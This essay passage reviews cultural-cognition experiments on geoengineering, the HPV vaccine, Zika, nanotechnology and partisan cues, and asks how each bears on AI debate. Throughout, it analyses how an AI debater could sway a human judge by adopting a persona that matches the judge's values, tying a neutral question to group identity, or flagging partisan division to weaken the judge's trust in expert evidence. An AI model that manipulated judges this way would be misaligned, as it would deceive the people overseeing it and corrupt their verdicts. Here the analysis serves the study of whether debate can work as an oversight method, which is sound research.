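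### Nuclear power and solution aversion

An earlier Cultural Cognition Project study looked at nuclear power, a less speculative technology than geoengineering. In *The Second National Risk and Culture Study*, Kahan, Gastil and colleagues (2007) report that hierarchical and individualistic participants were more willing to accept evidence of dangerous, human-caused warming when the proposed solution was nuclear power instead of pollution control. They attribute the difference to nuclear power affirming the identity of people with individualist values. The study as a whole drew on surveys and experiments with about 5,000 Americans, on subjects from school shootings to vaccination.

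This partly answers Skuce, since nuclear power already produced electricity without burning fossil fuels. A debater could honestly mention it, although calling it "the solution" to global warming would still be an exaggeration. However, the nuclear test, like the geoengineering experiment, came from Kahan's own research group.

Campbell and Kay (2014) separately proposed, in *Solution Aversion*, that people often deny a problem because they dislike its usual solutions, and tested the idea in four studies. As Campbell put it in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." The first three studies, a mix of correlational and experimental work, concerned environmental science and suggested that Republicans' greater scepticism stems partly from a conflict between their values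 and the most widely discussed remedies. When the proposed solution involved taxes or government regulation, only 22% of Republicans accepted an estimate of how much the world would warm, according to IFLScience.

The fourth study was about crime and found a similar pattern among liberals. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014), participants were asked how much Americans should worry about criminals who break into homes and attack people. Liberals expressed much more concern when they heard that gun control would reduce such violence than when they heard it would increase it. The effect therefore extends beyond conservatives and climate, and a debater could try the same approach on many factual questions, provided the judge cares about some policy that the answer seems to support.

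Solution aversion and identity-protective cognition predict the same result in Kahan's experiment but explain it differently. On Kahan's account, hierarchical individualists resist the climate study because accepting it could estrange them from people they depend on. On Campbell and Kay's account, disliking regulation is enough to cause the resistance, which could therefore occur in someone without strong ties to a political group. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing people who personally favour a policy that their group opposes, such as individualists who support a carbon tax. If the emission-limits story made these people doubt the study, group loyalty would be the more likely cause.

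The distinction affects how much precautions in an AI debate would help. Keeping verdicts private might reassure a judge who fears the disapproval of colleagues, but it wouldn't change the reaction of a judge who hates the thought of higher taxes. To find an affirming frame, a debater would need to know the first judge's group and the second judge's own opinions on policy.

### Later studies of geoengineering messages

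Later researchers mostly asked whether hearing about geoengineering weakens support for cutting emissions, so their results bear only indirectly on how people weigh evidence. *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science* (Fairbrother, 2016) is the most directly relevant because it also measured trust in the science. Fairbrother gave some members of a nationally representative British sample a brief introduction to solar radiation management, the kind of geoengineering that would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. For most people, the introduction changed neither their trust in climate science nor their willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy.

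Fairbrother's result agrees with the small average effect Kahan and colleagues found when they compared the geoengineering story with the traffic-lights story. It is weaker evidence against their theory, which predicts that people with opposing values will respond differently, because a result that holds for most people does not rule out an effect on a political minority. Fairbrother's brief introduction was also much plainer than a news story in which scientists promise that geoengineering will spare everyone the cost of regulation.

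Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, measured both behavior and stated views in a preregistered study of 2,284 American adults. Participants could donate some of the money they earned in the study to climate charities and click on links to climate petitions. They also reported whether they supported a carbon tax and intended to reduce their own emissions, under a scoring system designed to reward truthful answers. Information about solar radiation management had no significant effect, and further tests indicated that any average effect was too small to matter much.

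That makes moral hazard look less worrying, as Kahan and colleagues had argued, but it doesn't support the idea that learning about geoengineering makes people more concerned about the climate. The studies measured different outcomes, though, and someone can become slightly more worried without giving money or signing a petition. Neither Fairbrother nor Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo repeated the comparison behind Kahan's main result, in which people with opposing worldviews rated the same study after reading about either geoengineering or emission limits. The evidence that reading about geoengineering narrows the gap between those groups therefore still comes mainly from the original experiment, with support from the nuclear-power test and Campbell and Kay's studies.

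Another American experiment, *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2025), compared the effects of a message's frame and its source. Messages presented solar geoengineering as an addition to emission cuts, as a substitute for them or as a moral hazard. The speaker was either a researcher or a podcaster, and either a Republican or a Democrat. The speaker's party mattered most, and occupation made little difference. Republicans' support for solar geoengineering was 10% higher, and their trust in the speaker 34% higher, when the speaker was a Republican instead of a Democrat. Among Democrats, support was 7% higher and trust 28% higher when the speaker was a fellow Democrat.

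The experiment measured support for a technology, so it does not show that source cues would also outweigh frames when people judge whether a climate study is sound. The speaker's party changed trust in the speaker more than support for the technology, raising trust by about a third and support by a tenth or less. A debater that won a judge's trust by seeming to share the judge's politics would therefore not necessarily win the verdict.

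## The HPV vaccine: two opposing advocates, and a history of two vaccines

An AI debater can choose what kind of person to sound like as well as what to argue. It might write like a traditional conservative for one judge and a campaigner for equality for another. Kahan and colleagues tested how much a speaker's apparent values matter, using an experiment set up much like a debate before a judge. Participants read two opposing arguments about the HPV vaccine side by side, then gave their own view.

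### Two arguments about one vaccine

Human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sex and is the main cause of cervical cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a vaccine in 2006. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then recommended it for all girls aged 11 or 12, because it must be given before exposure to the virus. Kahan and colleagues expected hierarchical people to see more risk in vaccinating every schoolgirl, since it seemed to condone sex that defies traditional norms. They expected the same of individualists, who dislike interference in private decisions.

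In 2007 they asked 1,538 American adults the question online. One group of 254 people learned only that public health experts disagreed about vaccinating all girls. Another 252 read two opposing arguments from unnamed policy experts. The other 1,032 read the same two arguments, each below a fictional expert's photograph and book titles.

According to the argument in favour, nearly half of sexually active Americans contract HPV, the vaccine protects against the strains behind 70% of the resulting cancers, and the FDA had certified it as safe. Few girls know what HPV is, so the vaccine would hardly encourage them to have sex. According to the argument against, cervical cancer makes up less than 1% of American cancer cases, and vaccinated girls would feel falsely secure and have more unprotected sex. The vaccine might also have dangerous side effects, like many other FDA-approved medicines.

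Everyone answered seven questions, such as whether the vaccine is safe for young girls and whether it would make them more sexually active. Kahan and colleagues combined the answers into a score from 1 to 4, where a higher score means seeing more risk and less benefit. The table gives regression estimates for a person one standard deviation from the average on both worldview scales, not the average scores of actual groups.

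| What participants read | Hierarchical individualist | Egalitarian communitarian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, speakers unnamed | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Each side argued by its expected advocate | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Same advocates, sides swapped | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Two advocates equally close to the reader | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

The expected advocates are a hierarchical individualist who opposes the vaccine and an egalitarian communitarian who supports it.

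### Why balanced arguments widened the gap

The two groups barely differed before reading the arguments, but after reading both sides they were 0.57 apart. Kahan and colleagues attribute the change to biased assimilation, the tendency to credit information that fits what one is already inclined to believe and dismiss the rest. When opposing groups do this with the same balanced arguments, each can find more support for its own side, which can widen the gap between them. In an AI debate, this could happen even if neither debater tried to exploit the judge's loyalties.

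However, both groups saw more risk after reading the arguments, by 0.71 points among hierarchical individualists and 0.30 among egalitarian communitarians. Many participants may not have thought about side effects until they read about them in the argument against the vaccine.

The gap grew by 0.41 points, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. Neither hierarchy (p = 0.08) nor individualism (p = 0.40) significantly changed people's response to the arguments on its own, though the two together did. Kahan and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier research supports biased assimilation, the tendency to favour congenial evidence, more strongly than it supports polarisation, in which balanced arguments drive people further apart.

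Different prior beliefs about the vaccine are an unlikely explanation, because the two groups held such similar views at the start. Different levels of trust are a more plausible one. The argument in favour relies on the FDA's word, and the argument against casts doubt on it, so a reader who already distrusted federal regulators could reasonably give the first argument less weight. Kahan and colleagues suggest that later research examine trust in agencies such as the FDA.

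### Changing who makes each argument

For the third part of the experiment, Kahan and colleagues invented four experts, one for each combination of worldviews. They tested photographs and book titles on other participants until people reliably guessed the intended values. The egalitarian communitarian, for example, had written *People Before Profit!* All four were white men, so that differences in race or gender would not affect the results. Any expert could argue either side against any of the other three, which made 12 pairings, and each participant saw one at random.

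To measure how close a participant was to each expert, Kahan and colleagues treated the two worldview scales as the axes of a map. They then calculated:

affinity = distance to the vaccine's supporter − distance to its opponent

A positive number means the participant's values are closer to the opponent's. In the regression, each additional point of affinity raised the risk score by 0.19, holding the participant's worldview constant.

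Suppose a participant scores 3.0 on both hierarchy and individualism, the vaccine's opponent is at (3.2, 3.1), and its supporter is at (1.8, 1.9). The participant's distance is √(0.2² + 0.1²), or 0.22, from the opponent and √(1.2² + 1.1²), or 1.63, from the supporter. Affinity is therefore 1.40, and multiplying it by the coefficient of 0.19 gives 0.27. The participant should rate the vaccine 0.27 points riskier than if both experts had been equally close. If the experts swap sides, affinity becomes −1.40 and the rating falls 0.27 points below that baseline. Because the coefficient has a standard error of 0.07, the shift in each direction could plausibly range from 0.07 to 0.46 points.

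The table's estimates imply a smaller affinity, about 0.9. Swapping the advocates moves the hierarchical individualist by 0.34 points, compared with 0.53 in the illustration, but still shrinks the gap between the groups from 0.83 to 0.16. Participants were randomly assigned to the pairings, so the experts' apparent values probably caused the difference. It is harder to say how far naming the speakers widened the gap beyond 0.57, because Kahan and colleagues tested unnamed speakers in April 2007 and named ones in August, while the vaccine was in the news.

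The swap narrowed the gap, but it did not make everyone's judgment of the vaccine more accurate. Hierarchical individualists saw less risk, while egalitarian communitarians saw 0.33 points more, which moved them from just below the middle of the scale (2.5) to above it. Nobody could say what the correct rating was in the geoengineering experiment, but later research gives a much clearer answer for the HPV vaccine. CIDRAP's *One HPV vaccine dose may be enough* (2026), an opinion piece from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, cites reviews that found no link between the vaccine and serious side effects. One of those reviews also found that vaccinated women were 66% less likely to develop cervical cancer, based on studies lasting over five years.

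The swap therefore improved one group's judgment and worsened the other's. The two shifts are almost equal only because the regression uses the same rate of response to affinity for everyone, so the estimates cannot show whether the gain outweighed the loss.

### From fictional experts to an AI debater's persona

Kahan and colleagues varied who spoke and kept the arguments the same, including what each argument implied about sex, parents and government. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about a debater's adopted persona than about identity-affirming framing. The arguments did carry cultural meaning, since the one against the vaccine dwelt on teenage sex and pregnancy. To test framing, researchers would have to vary those passages while keeping the medical evidence and the speakers the same.

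An AI debater's persona might have less effect than the fictional experts did. Participants read that each expert taught at a major university and had written many books. A judge in an AI debate knows that a machine is speaking, and may suspect that it chose its persona to please. Kahan and colleagues warn of a similar problem in public debate. People know that interested parties have reasons to stage a surprising endorsement, and those who suspect staging may conclude that the endorsed position is the weaker one. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig calls this the "Orwell effect".

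Kahan and colleagues would rather have people with varied values argue sincerely on both sides. The last row of the table shows a version of this, with two experts equally close to the reader. The gap is then 0.50, well below the 0.83 with the expected advocates but close to the 0.57 with unnamed speakers. If two AI debaters both imitated the judge's values, neither would gain an advantage from seeming to share them, but judges from opposing groups might still disagree about as much as if neither debater had adopted a persona.

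### How the two vaccines reached the public

Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, ask why the HPV vaccine became controversial when the similar hepatitis B vaccine had not. Like HPV, hepatitis B can spread through sex and cause cancer (of the liver). After the CDC recommended vaccinating all children against hepatitis B, states across the country added the vaccine to those required for school. Public health boards normally make these additions, using powers delegated by state legislatures. Interest groups have little influence over the boards and so little reason to campaign. Most parents heard about the hepatitis B vaccine from their paediatricians. During the HPV dispute, more than 90% of 13- and 14-year-olds had received the hepatitis B vaccine.

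Merck, the manufacturer of the HPV vaccine Gardasil, instead asked the FDA for fast-track approval, which is reserved for products that address a serious enough threat. Cervical cancer qualified, but relying on it meant that the first approval covered only girls and women. A vaccine for girls alone against a sexually transmitted infection was new, and in 2006 *Time* was already writing about a war over the "promiscuity" vaccine.

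Merck also wanted states to require the vaccine quickly, so it paid for lobbying by Women in Government, a group known for promoting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Religious conservatives predictably objected. Merck also contributed to the campaign of Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who was popular with the religious right. In 2007 Perry ordered that Texas schoolgirls receive the vaccine. Journalists then uncovered the contributions, the legislature overturned the order before anyone was vaccinated under it, and Merck stopped lobbying. Dozens of states considered a law requiring the vaccine, but only Virginia passed one, after Merck agreed to open a factory there.

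Kahan and Landrum doubt that public health required this haste. The FDA approved the vaccine for boys in 2009, and groups representing the religious right had promised not to oppose approval if states did not make the vaccine compulsory. Speed may have mattered more to Merck, which had a commercial reason to establish Gardasil before the FDA approved a rival vaccine from GlaxoSmithKline.

As a result, most people first heard of the HPV vaccine through news of a political fight. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *HPV Vaccine*, the coverage featured rival experts whom viewers could easily identify with opposing cultural groups. This roughly matches the experiment's expected line-up, in which the gap was widest.

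### What a comparison of two vaccines can establish

The hepatitis B vaccine is good evidence that a vaccine against a sexually transmitted infection need not divide the public. But it differed from the HPV vaccine in several ways, and comparing only two vaccines can't show which differences caused the controversy over the HPV vaccine. The HPV vaccine was for girls only, it came before legislatures, and its manufacturer, Merck, was paying for the campaign. Critics also pointed out that Merck had made Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn over heart risks. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to baby, so parents could accept that vaccine without thinking about teenage sex.

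The history also comes largely from one researcher. Kahan and Landrum cite Kahan's own earlier article, *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, for the claim that states added the hepatitis B vaccine without controversy. They can answer the charge of hindsight, though, because public health experts warned about the political risks of Merck's campaign while it was under way.

Experiments support part of their explanation. The Cultural Cognition Project describes a 2010 study by Gollust, Dempsey and colleagues in which information about political conflict weakened people's usual confidence in public health experts. A debater can't run a national lobbying campaign, but it can easily tell the judge that a question divides the parties. If the judge then trusts expert evidence less, the remark would help the debater with less of that evidence on its side.

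A vaccine's route to approval probably isn't the whole explanation, because the HPV vaccine can conflict with people's values even without an American lobbying campaign. In the Netherlands, *Determinants of HPV-vaccination uptake and subgroups with a lower uptake* found that fewer girls received the vaccine in municipalities where Protestant Christian parties did well. Some Dutch Christian groups object to vaccination in general, but others object to this vaccine because the infection spreads through sex.

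American states provide a few more cases, but they are hard to interpret. Rhode Island introduced an HPV requirement through its health agency in 2015. *Vaccination Coverage Among Adolescents Aged 13–17 Years* (Pingali, Yankey and colleagues, 2026) shows that it has the highest coverage of any state, with 94.1% of teenagers having had at least one dose. But Rhode Island also leads the country on meningitis vaccination, which suggests that its success is not specific to HPV. Virginia, which acted through its legislature, also does fairly well. According to CIDRAP's *Study highlights state-level differences in HPV vaccine uptake*, teenagers there were 75% more likely to have received the vaccine than those in Alabama, the comparison state.

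### Whether the HPV vaccine stayed divisive

Nearly two decades after the controversy began, American parents still differed by party on the HPV vaccine. KFF, a health policy research organisation, and *The Washington Post* surveyed more than 2,700 parents (KFF, 2025). Among those with a child aged 9 or older, 76% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans said the child had received the vaccine or would probably or definitely do so. Among parents of younger children, the figures were 79% and 42%. The measles and polio vaccines were far less divisive, and at least eight in ten parents in each party were confident that they were safe.

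Uptake of the HPV vaccine has stalled below that of other vaccines for the same age group. Pingali and colleagues report that 77.7% of American teenagers had received at least one dose in 2025, the fourth year in a row without an increase, compared with 88.8% for the combined tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough vaccine. Politics cannot explain all of this shortfall. Coverage was 12 percentage points lower in rural areas than in cities, and Mississippi, which had the lowest HPV coverage at 49.5%, also had the lowest coverage for meningitis.

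The party gap among parents might also have more to do with COVID-19 than with Merck's campaign. *Is partisan conflict over COVID-19 vaccination eroding support for childhood vaccine mandates?* (Motta, 2023) cites polls in which Democrats and Republicans had vaccinated at roughly equal rates before the pandemic, but Republicans fell behind after the COVID-19 vaccines arrived. Hostility to the COVID-19 vaccines may have spread to other vaccines.

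Still, parents' explanations suggest that the original objections to the HPV vaccine persist. When KFF asked parents why they would refuse it, many gave reasons related to sex. One Republican parent described HPV as "a virus you get due to unwise behavior", and an independent thought children would take the vaccine as a sign that adults expected them to be sexually immoral. Others worried about side effects, a concern parents might have about any vaccine.

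Data from before the COVID-19 vaccines are less clear. Jo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Political Ideology and HPV Vaccine Awareness*, analysed a survey from the first half of 2020. About 43% of conservative men had heard of the HPV vaccine, compared with 64% of liberal men, but among women there was no significant difference by ideology. This looks more like a difference in knowledge than a cultural conflict, since people who have never heard of a vaccine can hardly have taken sides over it. More conservative views can also predict less hesitancy about the HPV vaccine, as *Effects of religion, politics and distance to providers on HPV vaccine attitudes* found among parents in rural Utah.

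The hepatitis B vaccine remained uncontroversial for a long time. *Political polarization, educational attainment, and childhood vaccination coverage in the United States* (Lin and Mirsattari, 2026) compared states by how they voted for president, using hepatitis B data mostly from 2014 to 2021. Average coverage was 91.1% in Democratic-voting states and 90.9% in Republican-voting ones, while measles vaccination differed by more than two percentage points. State averages can hide differences between families, however, and by 2025 a gap between Republican and Democratic parents had appeared. In KFF's *Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine* (2025), 13% of Republican parents and 3% of Democratic parents had skipped or delayed it.

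KFF collected those answers before December 2025, when a CDC advisory panel voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns whose mothers test negative for the virus. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime vaccine critic, had appointed the panel's members. The agency route that once kept this vaccine out of politics has thus become political. Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reports that a federal court issued a preliminary injunction in March 2026 against the health department over its changes to the vaccine schedule. Stobbe's *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (2026) reports that the CDC's process for recommending vaccines had halted by September.

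The number of HPV doses has become a political issue. Kennedy's department cut the recommended schedule to one dose in January 2026, a month after a trial of about 20,000 girls in Costa Rica was published. In the trial, one dose protected about as well as two, and both schedules were at least 97% effective against lasting infection with the two strains that cause most cervical cancers. The American Academy of Pediatrics is considering the same change, but according to the CIDRAP article, people could easily mistake its agreement for an endorsement of Kennedy. A judge who dislikes Kennedy could likewise suspect an AI debater of siding with him if it cited the trial to argue that one dose is enough.

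## Attaching identity to a question that had none

Lobbying and news coverage took months to make the HPV vaccine divisive, but a debater has only one transcript. The tactic can therefore work on a neutral question only if a few paragraphs can give the question that kind of cultural meaning. Kahan and colleagues tested this in 2016 using Zika, a disease Americans had only recently begun to worry about.

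They suspected that public disputes over risk begin with "antagonistic memes", phrases and arguments that tie a position on a factual question to contempt for a group. During the HPV dispute, for example, liberal commentators called Republican opponents of the vaccine morons, and a conservative accused its supporters of using teenage girls as lab rats. The rival explanation was that some risks divide people because of the nature of the risk or a country's history, in which case a single hostile news story should make little difference.

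Zika is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause microcephaly, an abnormally small head and brain, in babies whose mothers are infected during pregnancy. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Framing by Political Advocacy Groups May Jeopardize Public Understanding of Zika*, five months of surveys had found no meaningful cultural dispute over the virus. But campaigners were already trying to start one. A columnist called Zika "the latest undocumented immigrant to hit our shores", and climate activists presented it as a consequence of global warming.

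### Three stories about Zika

In the experiment, 2,400 American adults each read one of three news stories. All three contained the same accurate information about microcephaly and the same official advice on sex, travel and pregnancy. The health story added nothing political. The global-warming story opened with a warning from a campaign group, Save Our Planet, that mosquitoes carrying Zika would move into the United States as the climate warmed. In the immigration story, a group called Protect America's Borders warned that infected immigrants would bring in the virus. That story also blamed illegal immigration for unemployment, crime and crushing taxes.

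Participants then rated how much danger Zika posed to Americans and how worried they were that it would spread to where they lived. Kahan and colleagues combined the two answers into a score, measured in standard deviations from the sample average. The table gives the corrected paper's regression estimates for typical members of the two opposed groups.

| Story | Hierarchical individualist | Egalitarian communitarian | Gap |
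|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | -0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Global warming | -0.49 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Illegal immigration | 0.16 | -0.05 | -0.21 |

The global-warming story widened the gap by 0.30. The increase is statistically significant, but the true figure could be anywhere from just above zero to about 0.6. The whole increase came from hierarchical individualists, whose outlook the story threatened and who worried less than those who had read the health story. Egalitarian communitarians, whose outlook the story suited, worried no more than those who had read the health story.

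The immigration story raised concern about Zika among hierarchical individualists by 0.36 and lowered it among egalitarian communitarians by 0.30. This left hierarchical individualists, usually the less worried group, more worried by 0.21. That difference is probably about as large as its margin of error, so the story may only have closed the gap. The virus and the health advice were the same in all three stories, so Zika itself can't explain why different groups worried about it in different conditions.

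These shifts are larger than those in the geoengineering experiment, where a hierarchical individualist's rating of the climate study differed by 0.26 between the emission-limits and geoengineering stories. Concern about Zika differed by 0.65 between the global-warming and immigration stories. This may be partly because people had less settled views about Zika than about the climate, but the Zika stories were also more hostile and the two experiments measured different things.

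Averages across the whole sample hid most of this. Mean concern was 0.02 after the health story and 0.07 after the immigration story. It was slightly lower, at -0.10, after the global-warming story, even though that story gave readers an additional reason to fear Zika.

### What readers learned, and the policies they supported

Kahan and colleagues also tested what people knew about Zika, using 16 items on topics such as how the virus spreads and who should delay pregnancy. Scores were 0.12 standard deviations lower after the two charged stories than after the health story. This small drop would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 45th percentile. The drop was still 0.10 after the researchers removed the two items on whether global warming or illegal immigrants had spread the virus. The immigration story's effect on its own was just short of statistical significance.

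The lower scores were about equally common among people with different worldviews. A debater who turned a factual question into a cultural one might therefore leave judges in every group slightly worse informed. The side with the weaker evidence would have more to gain from that.

Neither charged story changed participants' support for policies against Zika, such as developing a vaccine, quarantining travellers and releasing genetically engineered mosquitoes, either overall or within any group. This counts against the theory, which holds that feelings about a risk shape views on policy as well as beliefs about facts. Kahan and colleagues reply that support was already high, leaving little room for change, and that repeated exposure might eventually have an effect. Both replies are reasonable, but a single experiment cannot confirm the second. On this evidence, a frame that changes how dangerous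 a judge thinks something is may not change what the judge thinks should be done about it.

### Misfearing

The study also measured "misfearing", a term Kahan and colleagues borrow from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for fear that follows the attitudes of a person's group instead of the actual danger. They chose false claims that people would be more inclined to believe if fearing Zika suited their group, and compared answers after the story that made fear welcome with answers after the story that made it unwelcome. The story that made fear welcome was about immigration for hierarchical individualists and about global warming for egalitarian communitarians.

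Among people of average science comprehension, the difference was only 3 or 4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. It was much larger among people one standard deviation above average. They were 27 points more likely to believe that Europe was having a Zika outbreak, 26 points more likely to believe that more American babies were being born with microcephaly, and 21 points more likely to believe that people always notice symptoms soon after infection.

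The claim about symptoms understates the danger, even though it sounds alarming. Someone who believes it might assume they aren't infected because they feel well, then pass the virus to a partner who is or may become pregnant. All three stories also advised men without symptoms to take precautions after visiting an affected area, so careful readers had reason to doubt the claim.

Kahan and colleagues assigned the stories in this experiment at random, which makes it stronger evidence than their climate survey. Both count against relying on more capable judges in AI debates, at least on questions that a debater can connect to group loyalty.

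There are two reasons for caution. People with better science comprehension accepted fewer false claims overall, so they may still be the better judges even if a frame sways them more. The statistical evidence that misfearing grows with science comprehension is also thin. A joint test of the relevant regression terms gives a p-value of about 0.04, and a result that close to the usual 0.05 threshold could easily fail to replicate.

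### Other explanations for the Zika results

Some of the changes in concern could be reasonable. If a reader already believes that illegal immigration is widespread, learning that it could spread Zika is a reason to worry more. A reader who rejects the link should ignore it and worry as much as someone who read the health story. Yet hierarchical individualists who read about global warming, and egalitarian communitarians who read about immigration, worried less than readers of the health story. They may have been protecting an identity. They may also have decided that a story with an obvious political purpose was exaggerating the whole threat, which is closer to ordinary distrust. The experiment did not measure how much readers trusted each story.

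Both charged stories also named a campaign group, so readers could have responded to the source instead of the frame. Kahan and colleagues consider a version of this explanation in which people save effort by following whichever side shares their politics. They object that the results do not reappear when left-right politics replaces the worldview scales, but only the global-warming effect disappears, while the immigration effect remains. They also argue that the most scientifically capable people, who showed the most misfearing, should not have been saving effort. This argument is better, but it depends on the weak statistical result. They accept that the experiment was not designed to settle the matter.

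Each charged story was congenial to one side and hostile to the other, so the experiment cannot show what a purely affirming remark would do, such as a friendly mention of new technology in a debate about a climate study. Zika was also not completely neutral, since the two groups were already 0.45 apart after the health story. Most of that gap followed the individualism scale. Kahan and colleagues had thought such a gap possible because individualists tend to doubt the value of public programmes. The charged stories therefore widened or reversed a modest existing difference.

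Participants answered right after reading, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted. This matters a lot for public health but much less for debate, where a judge usually gives a verdict soon after reading the transcript.

### Milder frames for an unfamiliar technology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre, comes closer to being a topic with no identity attached. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) brings together three experiments in which at least eight in ten participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology.

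The first study also appears in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*. Of about 1,850 adults, 350 read two balanced paragraphs on nanotechnology's benefits and risks, and the rest read nothing. On a four-point scale where higher scores mean more perceived benefit, individualists and communitarians who read nothing scored similarly, at 2.62 and 2.70. Among those who read the paragraphs, individualists scored 2.73 and communitarians 2.54. Neither paragraph mentioned a political group or a campaign. People seem to have connected nanotechnology with industry and the environment on their own, although the result is significant only on a one-sided test, which is less strict than a two-sided one.

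Another experiment tested frames directly. In April 2008, 1,600 adults read versions of a news article that differed only in the headline and the first and last paragraphs. All versions had the same balanced information in a shaded box. One emphasised consumer goods, and another emphasised using the technology to help the government monitor industrial pollution. The researchers expected the strongest reactions from white men with hierarchical and individualist values, whom earlier studies had found especially sceptical of environmental dangers.

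On a six-point scale of perceived risk, these men scored 2.74 after the consumer article and 3.18 after the pollution article. The share who agreed that the risks were likely to be large was 49% after the consumer article and 62% after the pollution article. Egalitarian communitarians scored about the same after both, at 3.03 and 3.01. The frames were much gentler than the Zika stories and named no hostile campaign group, so Kahan and Rejeski's result suggests that the effect does not require contempt. However, fewer than 80 of these men read each article. The experiment also had no unframed article for comparison, so it is unclear whether the consumer version reassured them or the pollution version alarmed them.

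The researchers specialize in cultural cognition, but they correctly predicted the effects of only two of the four frames. They expected an article about firms making money by cleaning up the environment to please both groups, but egalitarian communitarians saw more risk after reading it than after reading the consumer article (3.14 against 3.03). An article about detecting chemical and biological weapons was meant to divide hierarchical readers from individualists. It didn't, and it produced the highest risk ratings of the four. The researchers suspect that vivid references to arsenic in groundwater and to weapons attacks made people anxious about nanotechnology itself.

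Kahan and Rejeski warned that nanotechnology was on course to become as divisive as nuclear power, but by 2017 Kahan and colleagues were listing it among the many technologies that no sizeable American group was fighting over. Differences that appear after one reading evidently need something more, such as years of campaigning, to become lasting public disputes. In a debate, however, the difference only has to last until the verdict.

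### Party logos beside a climate chart

A reminder of group membership might matter even without an argument. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018), in *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*, showed liberals and conservatives a NASA chart of Arctic sea ice and asked them to forecast its extent in 2025. The long-term trend was steeply downward, but the last point was higher than the one before. At first, 74.1% of liberals and 60.6% of conservatives forecast a decline, even though the study paid up to $2.50 for accuracy.

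Everyone then had two chances to revise. Some worked alone, while others saw the average forecast of four people in a network that was half liberal and half conservative. In networks that showed no sign of anyone's politics, 88.3% of conservatives ended with the correct trend. Sloane's *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?* gives the figure for liberals as 86%. Other networks displayed the Democratic donkey and the Republican elephant at the bottom of the screen, and Centola told Sloane that the improvements "vanished completely" there.

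The effect of the logos looks smaller in the study's supplementary data. Conservatives' average forecasting error fell by 0.57 million square kilometres in the networks without logos and by 0.56 million in those with logos, compared with 0.33 million among people working alone. Only the networks without logos did significantly better than people working alone, but the two network figures are almost identical. The harm from the logos is clearer among conservatives who started with the wrong trend. Without logos, they lowered their forecasts significantly more than similar people working alone, and with logos they did not. The two kinds of network also ran in different periods, so some of the difference could reflect when people took part.

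Climate change already divided Americans, so this experiment shows at most that a small cue can activate an existing identity. But in a debate, a remark that Democrats believe one answer and Republicans the other could have the same effect as the logos. *How seeing a political logo can impair your understanding of facts* (Akpan, 2018) quotes Dannagal Young, a communications researcher who advises journalists to drop that kind of language.

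### What a debater would need

A debater who wanted to attach group identity to a neutral question within one transcript would need a believable link to an issue that already divides people. Both Zika stories had one, since mosquitoes do thrive in warm places and travellers do carry infections. Many questions that AI debates might settle, such as whether a proof contains an error, have no such link, and forcing one could make the debater look evasive. The judge's opinion would probably also have to be unsettled. Kahan and colleagues expect such links to have little effect once people of every outlook feel the same way about a risk. This limit offers less protection in AI debate, where judges may have no firm view of the question.

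The debater would also need to know or guess the judge's group. The immigration story raised concern in one group by about as much as it lowered concern in the other, so with a judge chosen at random it would be about as likely to backfire as to work. The two worldview groups outside the main comparison are even harder to predict from politics alone. Egalitarian individualists, for example, were about equally concerned after the immigration and global-warming stories (-0.17 and -0.15).

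Finally, the opponent would have to leave the link unchallenged. Participants in the Zika experiment read one story, and nobody told them that the health advice was the same whatever they thought about immigration or the climate. A debate opponent could point this out. None of these experiments tested how readers respond when they see both the frame and a reply to it.

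## Trials of messages matched to the reader's values, written by people and by language models

The experiments on geoengineering, the HPV vaccine, Zika and nanotechnology came mostly from one research group, and some had only a few hundred readers per version. Other researchers have since run much larger trials of the related technique of moral reframing, and of language models given information about the person they are trying to persuade. These trials give a better idea of how much more persuasive a message is when it is tailored to its reader, although most measure people's views on what should be done rather than on what is true.

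### A purity message about the environment

Most work on moral reframing relies on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five kinds: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. American liberals endorse the first two more strongly than conservatives do, and the other three less strongly. Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, suspected that environmental campaigns fail with conservatives because they appeal to liberal moral concerns. Their coders rated 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces, and harm was the most common moral theme in both.

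Feinberg and Willer then tested different wording on 308 American adults, each of whom read one of three texts. The harm message described the destruction people are causing and urged readers to care for the environment, with pictures of tree stumps, a barren coral reef and land cracked by drought. The purity message described how contaminated the environment had become and urged readers to clean and purify it. Its pictures showed pollution over a city, a person drinking dirty water and a forest covered in garbage. The third text was a history of neckties.

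Liberals gave much the same answers whichever text they read. Conservatives' attitudes to environmental protection were 0.60 points more favourable after the purity message than after the harm message, and 0.39 points more than after the history of neckties. Liberals and conservatives who read the purity message no longer differed significantly.

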